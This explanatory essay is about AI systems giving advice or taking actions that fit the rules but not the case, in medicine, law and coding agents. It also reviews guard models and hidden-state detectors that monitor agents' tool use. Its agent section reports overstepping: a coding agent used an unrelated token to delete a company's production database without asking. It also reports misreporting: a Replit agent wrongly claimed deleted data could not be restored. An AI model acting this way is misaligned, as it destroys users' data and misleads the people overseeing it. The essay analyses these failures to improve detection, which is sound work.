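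The count of three is probably too low. Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate recommendations were often a poor fit for Kenyan primary care, such as suggestions for tests that the clinics did not offer. The reviewers also classified at least one contextual error as a hallucination. The tool had flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but Nairobi is at about 1,800 metres, where thinner air makes slightly lower readings normal.

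The reviewers may also have been unable to detect many contextual errors. In 1,153 records, they found no mention of money, culture or limited resources that the advice had to allow for. In seven of the other 316, the advice didn't fit these circumstances. But a patient may be short of money without anyone recording it, and the reviewers rated 23% of the notes as inadequate or in need of significant improvement.

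The 7.8% may overstate the danger in another way. The reviewers classed 37 of the 115 responses as major concerns, and one reviewer contributed ten of those. A later audit found that many of the major concerns were judgment calls, and that in most the tool had failed to correct an existing error, such as a wrong treatment in the clinician's notes. Follow-up found no harm to patients.

Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), but acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. This difference may be partly an artefact, because a mistake that the tool merely endorsed would have stayed in the notes anyway.

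### Breathing support in intensive care

In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between two treatments for patients struggling to breathe: high-flow oxygen through the nose, and non-invasive ventilation, which usually pushes air into the lungs through a tight mask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the patient's data and notes, a summary of the guidelines, and a recommendation from a separate statistical model, which it could accept or correct.

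Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases. Claude's recommendation matched the guidelines in 19 (95%), but the physicians' overall verdict was in its favor in only 13 (65%). So at least six of the seven recommendations they rejected followed the guidelines.

Some of these were clear contextual errors. The physicians identified right ventricular failure, vomiting blood and an altered mental state as possible reasons to avoid ventilation that Claude had missed. Mask ventilation is a standard treatment for some flare-ups of chronic lung disease, but a patient who is vomiting blood could inhale the blood. The researchers had not designed the prompt to emphasize such dangers, partly because staff have to check for many of them at the bedside.

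Other disagreements were matters of opinion, as either treatment was acceptable in several cases. The three physicians individually agreed with Claude in 17, 14 and 15 cases. The sample was also only 20 cases, which the team chose to be challenging. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval around 65% would run from about 43% to 82%. The study shows that guideline-compliant advice can be wrong for the patient, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

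### A stated fact is ignored

Amoxicillin-clavulanate treats pneumonia, but it contains a form of penicillin, so it is the wrong choice for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 prescribing questions built around such conflicts, using real hospital records. Each question gives the patient's history and the events since admission, then asks which drugs to prescribe. A language model wrote each wrong option by taking the reasoning behind a correct prescription, ignoring or changing one fact in it, and choosing a drug to fit the altered version, so the option would suit a slightly different patient.

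The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of drugs for 46.1% of questions. Leaving out one correct drug counts as a failure, so the other 53.9% may not all be contextual errors. The answer key is also correct only if the hospital's doctors prescribed correctly.

Chen and colleagues found two common patterns when they studied individual errors. Sometimes a model overlooked a fact stated in the record, like the residents in Weiner and Schwartz's pilot who obtained the deciding information but didn't use it. Other times it failed to draw a clinical conclusion from the observations it had. Medical knowledge alone doesn't seem to prevent such errors. GPT-4o answered over 89% of a set of medical licensing exam questions correctly but scored only 58.9 out of 100 on the prescribing questions, even with partial credit. Extra training on medical material raised models' scores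 by at most 2.2 points.

A developer could try repeating the patient's allergy list at the end of the prompt, because allergies predictably matter to prescribing. But a developer couldn't repeat every line that might prove decisive in a long record.

### Familiar cases with one detail changed

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), Hou, Liu and colleagues tested whether models detect when a drug safety rule starts or stops applying. They took rules from published sources, such as a list of drugs that older adults should generally avoid, and wrote linked cases that differ in a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function. The question and the candidate drugs stay the same, but the changed detail makes a different answer correct.

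All 28 models did worse on these cases than on ordinary guideline questions, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 45.1%. The two sets contain different questions, so some of that drop may reflect difficulty. The results for the linked cases themselves are more informative:

| Model | Correct when a warning starts to apply | Correct when a warning stops applying | Both cases in a pair correct |
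|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |

Most models were worse at dropping a familiar warning than at raising one, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Contextual errors therefore include needless caution. If a drug is risky only after a certain age, warning a younger patient off it may deprive them of the best treatment. Hou and colleagues found that models often mentioned the changed detail in their explanations but still gave the old answer.

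Gemini's overall accuracy on the altered cases was 69.9%. If its two answers in each pair were independent, it would get both right about 49% of the time (0.699²), which is almost exactly the observed rate. Knowing the rule should help with both cases and raise that rate. A likely reason it didn't is that a model giving the same answer to both cases must get one wrong.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) found similar persistence in diagnosis. Each of its 5,383 pairs contains a typical case and a version with the key symptoms replaced so that a competing disease is the right diagnosis. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed the typical case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 43.0% of the time. The rate was 51.9% for GPT-5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 ignored the new symptoms completely in more than 35% of its errors.

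A wrong diagnosis is a false statement about the patient, so this test measures the habit behind contextual errors rather than the errors themselves. The pairs also come from cases in which two diseases were initially almost equally likely, which makes them harder than most. All three models now have successors.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher test. AI agents altered exam questions that a model had answered correctly, for up to five rounds, until the model made a mistake. On average, 94% of the correct answers eventually failed. The alterations included reversing the question and adding physiologically impossible details, so the result measures how easily an attacker can mislead a model more than how often its advice fails to fit a patient.

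### The wrong guideline

Surgery is a standard treatment for many lung tumours that have not spread. A plan that perfectly followed the guideline for those tumours would still be wrong for a patient whose cancer has reached other organs.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system to prevent this mistake and tested it on 1,000 lung cancer cases. It works in three steps:

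1. A language model extracts facts such as the size and spread of the tumour from the patient's record.
2. Ordinary program code applies fixed rules to those facts and selects one of nine guidelines.
3. The language model writes a treatment plan from the selected guideline.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the plans scored 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference plans. When the researchers supplied all nine guidelines instead of the selected one, the score fell to 49.8.

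Choosing the wrong guideline probably explains only part of that drop. When the language model, rather than the code, selected a guideline and then wrote the plan from it, the drop was only 4.7 points. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from the eight irrelevant guidelines in the prompt, which could distract the model or lead it to mix treatments meant for different patients.

The model was still unreliable at choosing a guideline. Given the same patient facts and the rules for entering each guideline, it made the choice implied by the clinicians' plans 59.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the code. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 58.3%. Adding worked examples lowered its score to 35.4%, and taking a vote among five samples raised that only to 36.1%. Larger models might choose better, since all the models in the study had seven or eight billion parameters.

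Supplying too little of a guideline causes a different problem, because the model can miss treatment the patient needs. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a patient with Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the gut) and an infected channel near the anus. A model that received only the guideline's section on investigations ordered every required scan but left out antibiotics, which appeared in the treatment section. When given the whole guideline, it included them.

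### The deciding fact is never mentioned

Resting in a dark room is reasonable advice for many headaches, but it is dangerous for someone with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The classic warning sign is pain that begins suddenly. A user who writes only "I have a terrible headache" has not said how the pain began, and the advice should depend on that.

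*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that shows how often people leave out such facts. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and answered what might be wrong and what care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

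When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* explains that participants often didn't know what information to give the models.

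However, missing facts account for less than half of the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, or about 69% on average. The success rate therefore fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Participants had trouble picking out the right suggestion because only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

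The models also caused some of the first drop. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages. One response recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues' results give a reason to test that with real people. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants. Abbasian and colleagues' question-asking agent greatly improved diagnoses, but so far this has been shown only with simulated patients.

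### Checking the literature and the patient's record

Checking advice against medical literature, such as guidelines and drug references, works well for catching falsehoods. In Normand and colleagues' review of NHS records, the model mistook Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. Looking up the brand would have corrected all three errors, but most of the failures in that study were not factual.

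The literature also describes exceptions. A drug reference will include the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, but it cannot reveal who takes warfarin. A check that compares only the recommendation with the literature therefore gives the same result for both members of a matched pair. To tell them apart, it has to use the patient's record as well:

1. Find the circumstances in which the literature advises against the recommendation.
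2. Search the record for each one and mark it as present, absent or unknown.
3. If one is present, compare the recommendation with the alternatives. If one is unknown and could change the decision, ask about it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a diagnostic system that sorts the patient's symptoms in much the same way and compares them with those expected for each disease. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the system raised the share of pairs in which both diagnoses were right from 11.9% to 24.2%. The sorting accounts for only part of the improvement, because the system had first learned from thousands of similar cases.

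*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the antibiotic vancomycin is contraindicated for an 83-year-old in intensive care. Her blood tests showed severe kidney impairment, but the prompt did not name the condition. Given neither the test results nor a database linking drugs to diseases, the model answered no. A checker has to recognize kidney failure from the numbers and then connect it to the drug, which matching words in the record would not do. Doctors often give vancomycin to such patients at an adjusted dose, so a match justifies a closer look but does not show that the drug is wrong for the patient.

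*MedGuardBench* (2026) provides test data for safety checks that take the patient into account. Its artificial patient profiles have separate fields for facts such as allergies, stage of pregnancy and kidney function. For several fields, the instructions for creating the profiles limit "None" to about a third of cases, so serious conditions are far more common than among ordinary users. This is useful for testing whether a checker notices these conditions, but it makes it hard to predict how often the checker would raise false alarms in practice.

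Real records are also harder to interpret. In Normand and colleagues' study, a woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model treated the second as a duplicate and recommended stopping it, but her doctor had intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. A checker that only looked for repeated drugs would have made the same mistake.

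The most important fact may not be in the record. Another patient, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease, had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. Good evidence supports each drug for people with her heart conditions, but the reviewing clinician considered the plan inappropriate at her stage of life. A checker could have questioned the plan because her frailty was in the record. But the coded data did not include her goals for treatment, so someone would have had to ask her about them.

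## Legal advice based on correct law that does not apply

Every legal rule applies only to certain places, dates, courts and kinds of dispute. A lawyer or a chatbot can state a rule correctly and still give bad advice to someone whose case the rule does not cover. The medical tests mostly concerned the first of the three standards of fit (outcome, governing rule and permission). A legal adviser also has to establish which rule governs the case.

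### How correct law fails to apply

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how laws differ between places with the example of a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a parent's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

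Laws also change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German tenant who emails his landlord in February 2025 to object to the termination of his lease. The email is valid, but before January 2025 the objection would have needed a handwritten signature.

The newest law can also be the wrong one to apply. In another of their examples, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. Police can now do this in such cases, but the law that lets them took effect that August, so the order was unlawful. The earlier law did have an emergency exception, which would have let the officer order the sample himself if no judge had been available and waiting would have endangered the evidence. A chatbot that applied only the general rule would get that version of the case wrong.

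The right rule can also depend on the court. A trial court deciding whether to award legal fees applies a different test from an appeal court reviewing the award. Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, confused the two when Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested it for *Hallucination-Free?*

Finally, a law can apply to a client's case but not help him get what he wants. The German tenant can object in order to stay in the flat. If he would rather leave with some money for the move, negotiating may suit him better, even though he has the right to object.

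### A California rule in Munich

Suppose a father asks a chatbot, "My 16-year-old wants a one-year online membership. Can I say yes, or will she be stuck with it if she loses interest?" The chatbot replies that he can safely agree. It accurately quotes section 6710 of California's Family Code, which generally lets a minor cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards.

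This advice is reasonable for a father in San Diego but is a contextual error for a father in Munich, because under German law his approval can make the contract binding. If he follows the advice, he could commit his daughter to the full year.

| Question | San Diego | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Does the section exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the section still in force? | Yes | Yes |
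| Does it govern this contract? | Yes | No |

A citation checker normally covers the first three questions, so it passes both answers. To answer the last one, it would need information about where the family lives and which country's law applies to a cross-border contract.

A truth probe has a similar problem. The sentence about California is true in both conversations. "You can safely agree" is false only in the Munich conversation, and a probe could in principle detect that if the father has mentioned the city. But a probe trained on general facts has not been trained to check whether a statute applies where the client is.

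As with the sore knee, repeated sampling gives a warning only if some answers cite German law and others cite California law. If the father doesn't say where he lives, the model has to ask, although a message in German or a price in euros would be a strong hint.

### Real sources that do not support the answer

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools that search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model. Vendors had promoted this technique as a cure for hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

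The team preregistered 202 questions, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. The answers to 70 of the questions depended on jurisdiction or date. Another grader agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

Magesh and colleagues graded both the answer and its source. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation of the case that established the right is accurate. "Yes" with no source is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer. "Yes" with a citation of *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, is "misgrounded", meaning the source does not support the claim or does not apply. "No" is incorrect. The study counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, so a tool could hallucinate without inventing a source.

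They also looked for the causes of each hallucination. One was "inapplicable authority", which covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court and sources that a later court has overruled. Multiplying its share of the hallucinations by the hallucination rate gives a rough figure for how often it affected an answer:

| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinated answers | Hallucinations involving inapplicable authority | As a share of all answers |
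|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 38% | 6% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 34% | 6% |

Some of these errors are falsehoods rather than contextual errors. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The claim that this standard is current law is false regardless of who asks.

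An ordinary citation check would still have missed the error, because the tool linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the old standard and had not been overturned. According to the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*, *Reynolds* also carried a positive symbol in the database's system for tracking whether cases are still good law.

Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations marked as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. If so, removing the citations made the errors harder to find, because there was no citation to check.

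These scores are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. By October 2025, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI had found that AI products matched or beat lawyers at legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

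Jurisdiction was still a weak point. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the specialist legal tools did worse than ChatGPT when Vals AI asked for a survey of a single statute across all 50 US states. Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, speculated that some tools might lack coverage of certain states or hold outdated law.

### Tests that vary the date or the place

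*CALRK-Bench* (2026) notes that most general legal benchmarks take the governing rule as given. A high score on them shows that a model can apply a rule, but not that it can choose the right one. Several tests from 2026 examine that choice in language models.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used Chinese court judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021, but the old law generally still governs events from before then. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. The score is the number of correct provisions divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. These are the results for five models, each at its highest reasoning setting:

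| Model | Old law governs | New law governs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Leaving out a relevant provision also lowers the score, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either number alone. Ignorance of the law doesn't explain the gap, because all nine models in the main group, including the first three in the table, could tell old provisions from new ones at least 88% of the time and answered more than 80% of questions about the timing rules correctly. They seem to have used the new law by default, which works for most current disputes but fails when the events are old enough that the old law still applies.

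Reminding Gemini 3.1 Pro to consider when the events happened, without giving it a rule for choosing between versions of the law, raised its score on old-law cases to about 0.5. Reminders also made models less certain. A fuller hint that explained the rules raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 0.02 to 0.45, but the average entropy of its next-token probabilities also rose, from 0.32 to 0.46, in the parts of its reasoning about the version of the law. An error detector that treats low entropy as a sign of a correct answer would therefore have rated the answers given without the hint as more likely to be correct, although nearly all of them were wrong.

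Yang and colleagues tested models with questions that apply the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time. When it had to match several conclusions to their jurisdictions, it got the whole set right only 43.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The drop may overstate GPT-5.6's confusion about the law. Its accuracy on each jurisdiction, scored separately, was only 47% to 51%, so when it made a mistake, it usually got all three wrong. Mixing up two countries would often leave the third correct, so the answer format may explain part of the drop. The 99.6% is probably inflated too, because the team kept only questions on which three other models had agreed.

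Using the wrong version of a law doesn't always ruin an answer. On Thai legal questions, *NitiBench+* (2026) found that giving models the current text of a law that had since changed lowered their scores by about 0.25 points out of 10, and that missing a repealed law lowered them by about 0.8. Many amendments presumably leave most of the reasoning intact. Prior and colleagues kept only questions where the amendment changed the result, which makes their test harder but closer to a set of matched pairs.

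### Whether written rules make fit checkable

There is a good argument that contextual errors should be easier to detect in law than anywhere else. A medical guideline can be wrong for a patient for reasons that nobody has written down. A legal exception usually counts only if a legislature or a court has recognized it, so a checker can look it up. The procedure would be:

1. List the conditions under which the rule applies, such as place, date, court and exceptions.
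2. Turn each condition into a statement about the case, such as "The tenant sent his objection after 31 December 2024."
3. Check each statement against the facts, and ask the client about any that remain unknown.

Every contextual error about which rule governs then becomes a false statement that somebody can check. Results from Prior and colleagues support this. They built a system that finds the date in a question and retrieves only the provisions in force on that day. On questions about recent amendments, two models reached the right outcome 24% and 40% of the time without the system, and 83% to 87% with it. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing could have contributed. But the share of answers with fully correct reasoning also rose, from zero to about half. Ordinary web search helped less, and on questions about older law it did worse as the events got older.

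The questions stated the date plainly, but real disputes often involve several dates. Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 judgment on a guarantee from 2016, with a new law taking effect in between. A date filter can't work until someone decides which event determines the applicable law. Under China's rules, the new Code can also apply to earlier events in some circumstances, including when it better protects the parties' rights. Deciding whether it does so is a legal judgment, so comparing dates can't always settle which law applies.

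Many rules contain what legal philosophers call open-textured words, which leave similar room for judgment. The California statute gives a young person "a reasonable time" after turning 18 to cancel a contract. A week is surely reasonable and ten years surely isn't, but lawyers could disagree about 14 months. A checker can write down "14 months was a reasonable time" without being able to determine whether it is true. It could still use similar cases to estimate how a court would rule, and flag an answer that promises the client a win.

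*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) offers some evidence that detection is harder when a question has competing conclusions. Its models were trained to score legal answers, mostly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria, and then tested on American questions. For one model, the training improved accuracy by 16.2 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, but by only 4.3 points on bar exam questions, which had more complex facts and competing conclusions. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

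Expert graders disagree about some of these judgments too. When Prior and colleagues compared their automated grader with a legal expert, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 out of 1 on whether the outcome was right, but 0.55 on whether the answer cited the right provisions.

Strategic advice is even harder to check, because the governing law may not be in dispute. Suppose a client can settle for €30,000 or go to trial, which costs €15,000 and brings in €100,000 if the client wins. If the chance of winning is p, a trial is worth 100,000p − 15,000 euros on average, which is more than the settlement when p is above 45%. A lawyer who puts the chance at 40% should recommend settling, and one who puts it at 50% should recommend a trial. Both may be competent, and no statute can determine which estimate is better.

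A checker can still test what each recommendation assumes about the client. If losing would leave the client unable to pay the rent, a trial may be the wrong choice even with a 50% chance of winning. That fact has to come from conversation with the client, and *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates such consultations, suggests that models could be better at eliciting such facts. On Chinese law, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for the fidelity of its claims but 0.64 for its questions to the client.

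## Agent actions that do not fit the situation or the permission given

An agent can do harm before anyone reads what it has written. It acts on other people's files, accounts and money, so its actions must also meet the third standard of fit, which is permission.

A tool call is neither true nor false, and it may be hard to tell from its text whether it is appropriate. Programmers routinely delete and rebuild databases in a test environment, which is a copy of the system that no real customers use. The same command can ruin a company if it is run on the live system. A detector that reads only the command gives it the same score in both cases, as in the matched pairs about ibuprofen.

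An agent's permissions are hard to establish because users rarely list what it may do. They write "clean up old branches" or "fix the login error", and the agent has to infer which steps the request covers.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

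1. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.
3. To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets a program issue commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
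4. It sent Railway a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

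Several facts made the deletion wrong, and they fall under different standards:

| Deciding fact | Where the agent could have found it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held live customer data | By checking which environments used the volume | Outcome |
| Deleting the volume also deleted its backups | Railway's documentation | Outcome |
| The token was meant for managing web domains | By asking PocketOS | Permission |
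| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's instructions | Permission |

In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a user who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions sent by programs. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones were available but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

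When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. If the explanation is accurate, though, the deletion was based partly on a false assumption. A checker could have looked up the claim "This volume is used only in staging" before the command ran.

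As in the miners case, the agent could have been nearly certain of that statement and still have been wrong to act on it. Suppose that deleting the volume would save €50 of an engineer's time if it held only test data and would cost €100,000 if it held live data. If the probability of live data is p, deletion saves an average of 50(1 − p) − 100,000p euros, which is negative when p is above about one in 2,000. A detector that gave the statement a 99.9% probability of being true would therefore be wrong to let the command through.

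The outcome might have been fine if the volume had held only test data. But the action was inappropriate whatever the volume held, because the agent used a key meant for something else to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

The agent's reply cited an instruction never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume, as the agent did, is not a git command. A checker that matched only the rule's wording would have found no violation, although the deletion plainly defeated the rule's purpose.

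In an earlier case, by contrast, the user had stated the deciding fact. Fortune reported in July 2025 that an agent made by Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then did. A fact-checker could have caught this second error, which was a falsehood, but the agent had already deleted the database. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on the first could not reach the second.

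### Identical actions with different tools

A common way to catch harmful output is to have a separate model, called a guard model, label another model's messages or actions safe or unsafe. Most guard models were built for chat, where a harmful message can often be recognized on its own. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) contrasts harmful content with unsafe tool use, where every message looks harmless but the action does not fit the interaction that led to it. In the paper's example, an agent pays an invoice with the correct vendor and amount, but the user had authorized it only to review the invoice.

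Three open guard models were tested on 180 matched pairs of transcripts. The transcripts in each pair have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that the action calls. In one pair, a user gives an agent their Twitter login so it can post a summary. The safe version's login tool has two inputs called "username" and "password", each with a description. In the unsafe version, the inputs are called "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so the tool doesn't make clear which one takes the password.

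The measure was rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe version gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. As with AUROC, random guessing gives 0.5, but rank accuracy compares each transcript only with the other version in its pair.

All three guards' outputs scored at or below chance. The tool descriptions in their input contained the deciding fact, but the guards performed no better than a detector without it. The same guards scored above 0.7 on 258 pairs that differed in harmful content.

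Jiao and Anderson then looked for the missing distinction in the models' hidden states, much as researchers do with truth probes. For pair i, let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the hidden states at the last token of the unsafe and safe transcripts. The direction they used is the average difference between the two, scaled to length 1:

v = Σᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / ‖Σᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)‖

The score for a new transcript with hidden state h is v · h. Every test of v used pairs that had not been used to compute it. Rank accuracy reached 0.94 inside the guards and 0.98 inside general-purpose models. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer, which a guard uses to produce its label.

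A direction like this might detect only that some tool in the list has a poor description. To check, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, which should leave the action as safe as before. These are the results for the best layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Called tool edited, against the original | 0.981 |
| Unused tool edited, against the original | 0.544 |
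| Called tool edited, against unused tool edited | 0.956 |

The direction therefore responds to the link between the action and the tool it uses. A shallower explanation is still possible for some pairs. Where the edit shortened an input's name, an unchanged call might still contain the old name, and the direction could be tracking only that mismatch. But in 90 of the 180 pairs, the edit removed only information about types and default values. A rank accuracy of 0.981 means three or four mistakes across all 180 pairs, so even if every mistake was among those 90, the direction ranked about 96% of the 90 correctly.

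This is the best evidence so far that hidden states can combine an action with a fact elsewhere in the prompt, which is necessary for detecting a contextual error. The evidence about permission is more limited, because none of the 180 pairs varied what the user had agreed to or whether a database was live. Nobody ran the edited transcripts to see whether the vague descriptions caused harm. If PocketOS's agent had nothing in its context about which environments shared the volume, no direction in its hidden states could have supplied that information.

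### Two kinds of danger, two directions

A single "unsafe" direction may not cover both unsafe tool use and harmful content. Jiao and Anderson computed a direction for each and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed near zero through most layers of both general-purpose models they tested.

Two badly estimated directions would also look perpendicular, so the researchers split the pairs for each danger into halves and estimated a direction from each half. The directions from the two halves agreed well, with similarities of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other. Each direction was also better at ranking pairs for its own danger than pairs for the other danger.

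The two sets of pairs came from different collections. In one set, the paired transcripts differed in a tool's description, and in the other, they differed in the agent's own words. These differences between the sets could explain some of the separation, so Jiao and Anderson ran a test within a single collection. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe transcripts from safe ones, then fitted a detector for each danger. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the danger they were fitted to detect and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

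Scores that far below 0.5 are probably a product of the method. If the removed direction is the difference between the average unsafe transcript and the average safe one, the remaining directions for the two dangers must point opposite ways, because their weighted sum is now zero. A detector for one danger would then rank unsafe transcripts of the other below safe ones, even if the two directions were originally similar. The angle between the original directions is better evidence, and it suggests that a guard trained on harmful messages may not learn to recognize tool misuse.

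### A drop on unfamiliar tests

Jiao and Anderson used these results to build a detector called TACIT, which reads the hidden states of an unmodified model and outputs a safety score. They trained it on transcripts from six collections and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The best version scored 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the strongest guard, AgentDoG-4B.

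They also trained it on five collections at a time and tested it on the sixth:

| Collection | TACIT, trained on all six | TACIT, this one held out | AgentDoG-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 | 61.1 |

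(The last two columns cover every transcript in each collection, and the first covers only a held-out share.)

The advantage over the guard shrinks from about 24 points to under five. On TraceSafe, where about half of the transcripts are unsafe, a score of 48.3 is no better than chance. Yet a simple direction ranked matched pairs from TraceSafe with 98% accuracy. Ranking a pair only requires identifying the worse of two nearly identical transcripts, and the direction came from other pairs with the same kinds of edit. A working detector has to classify one transcript at a time with a fixed threshold, and the dangers may be new to it. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that truth probes failed on kinds of lying outside their training data.

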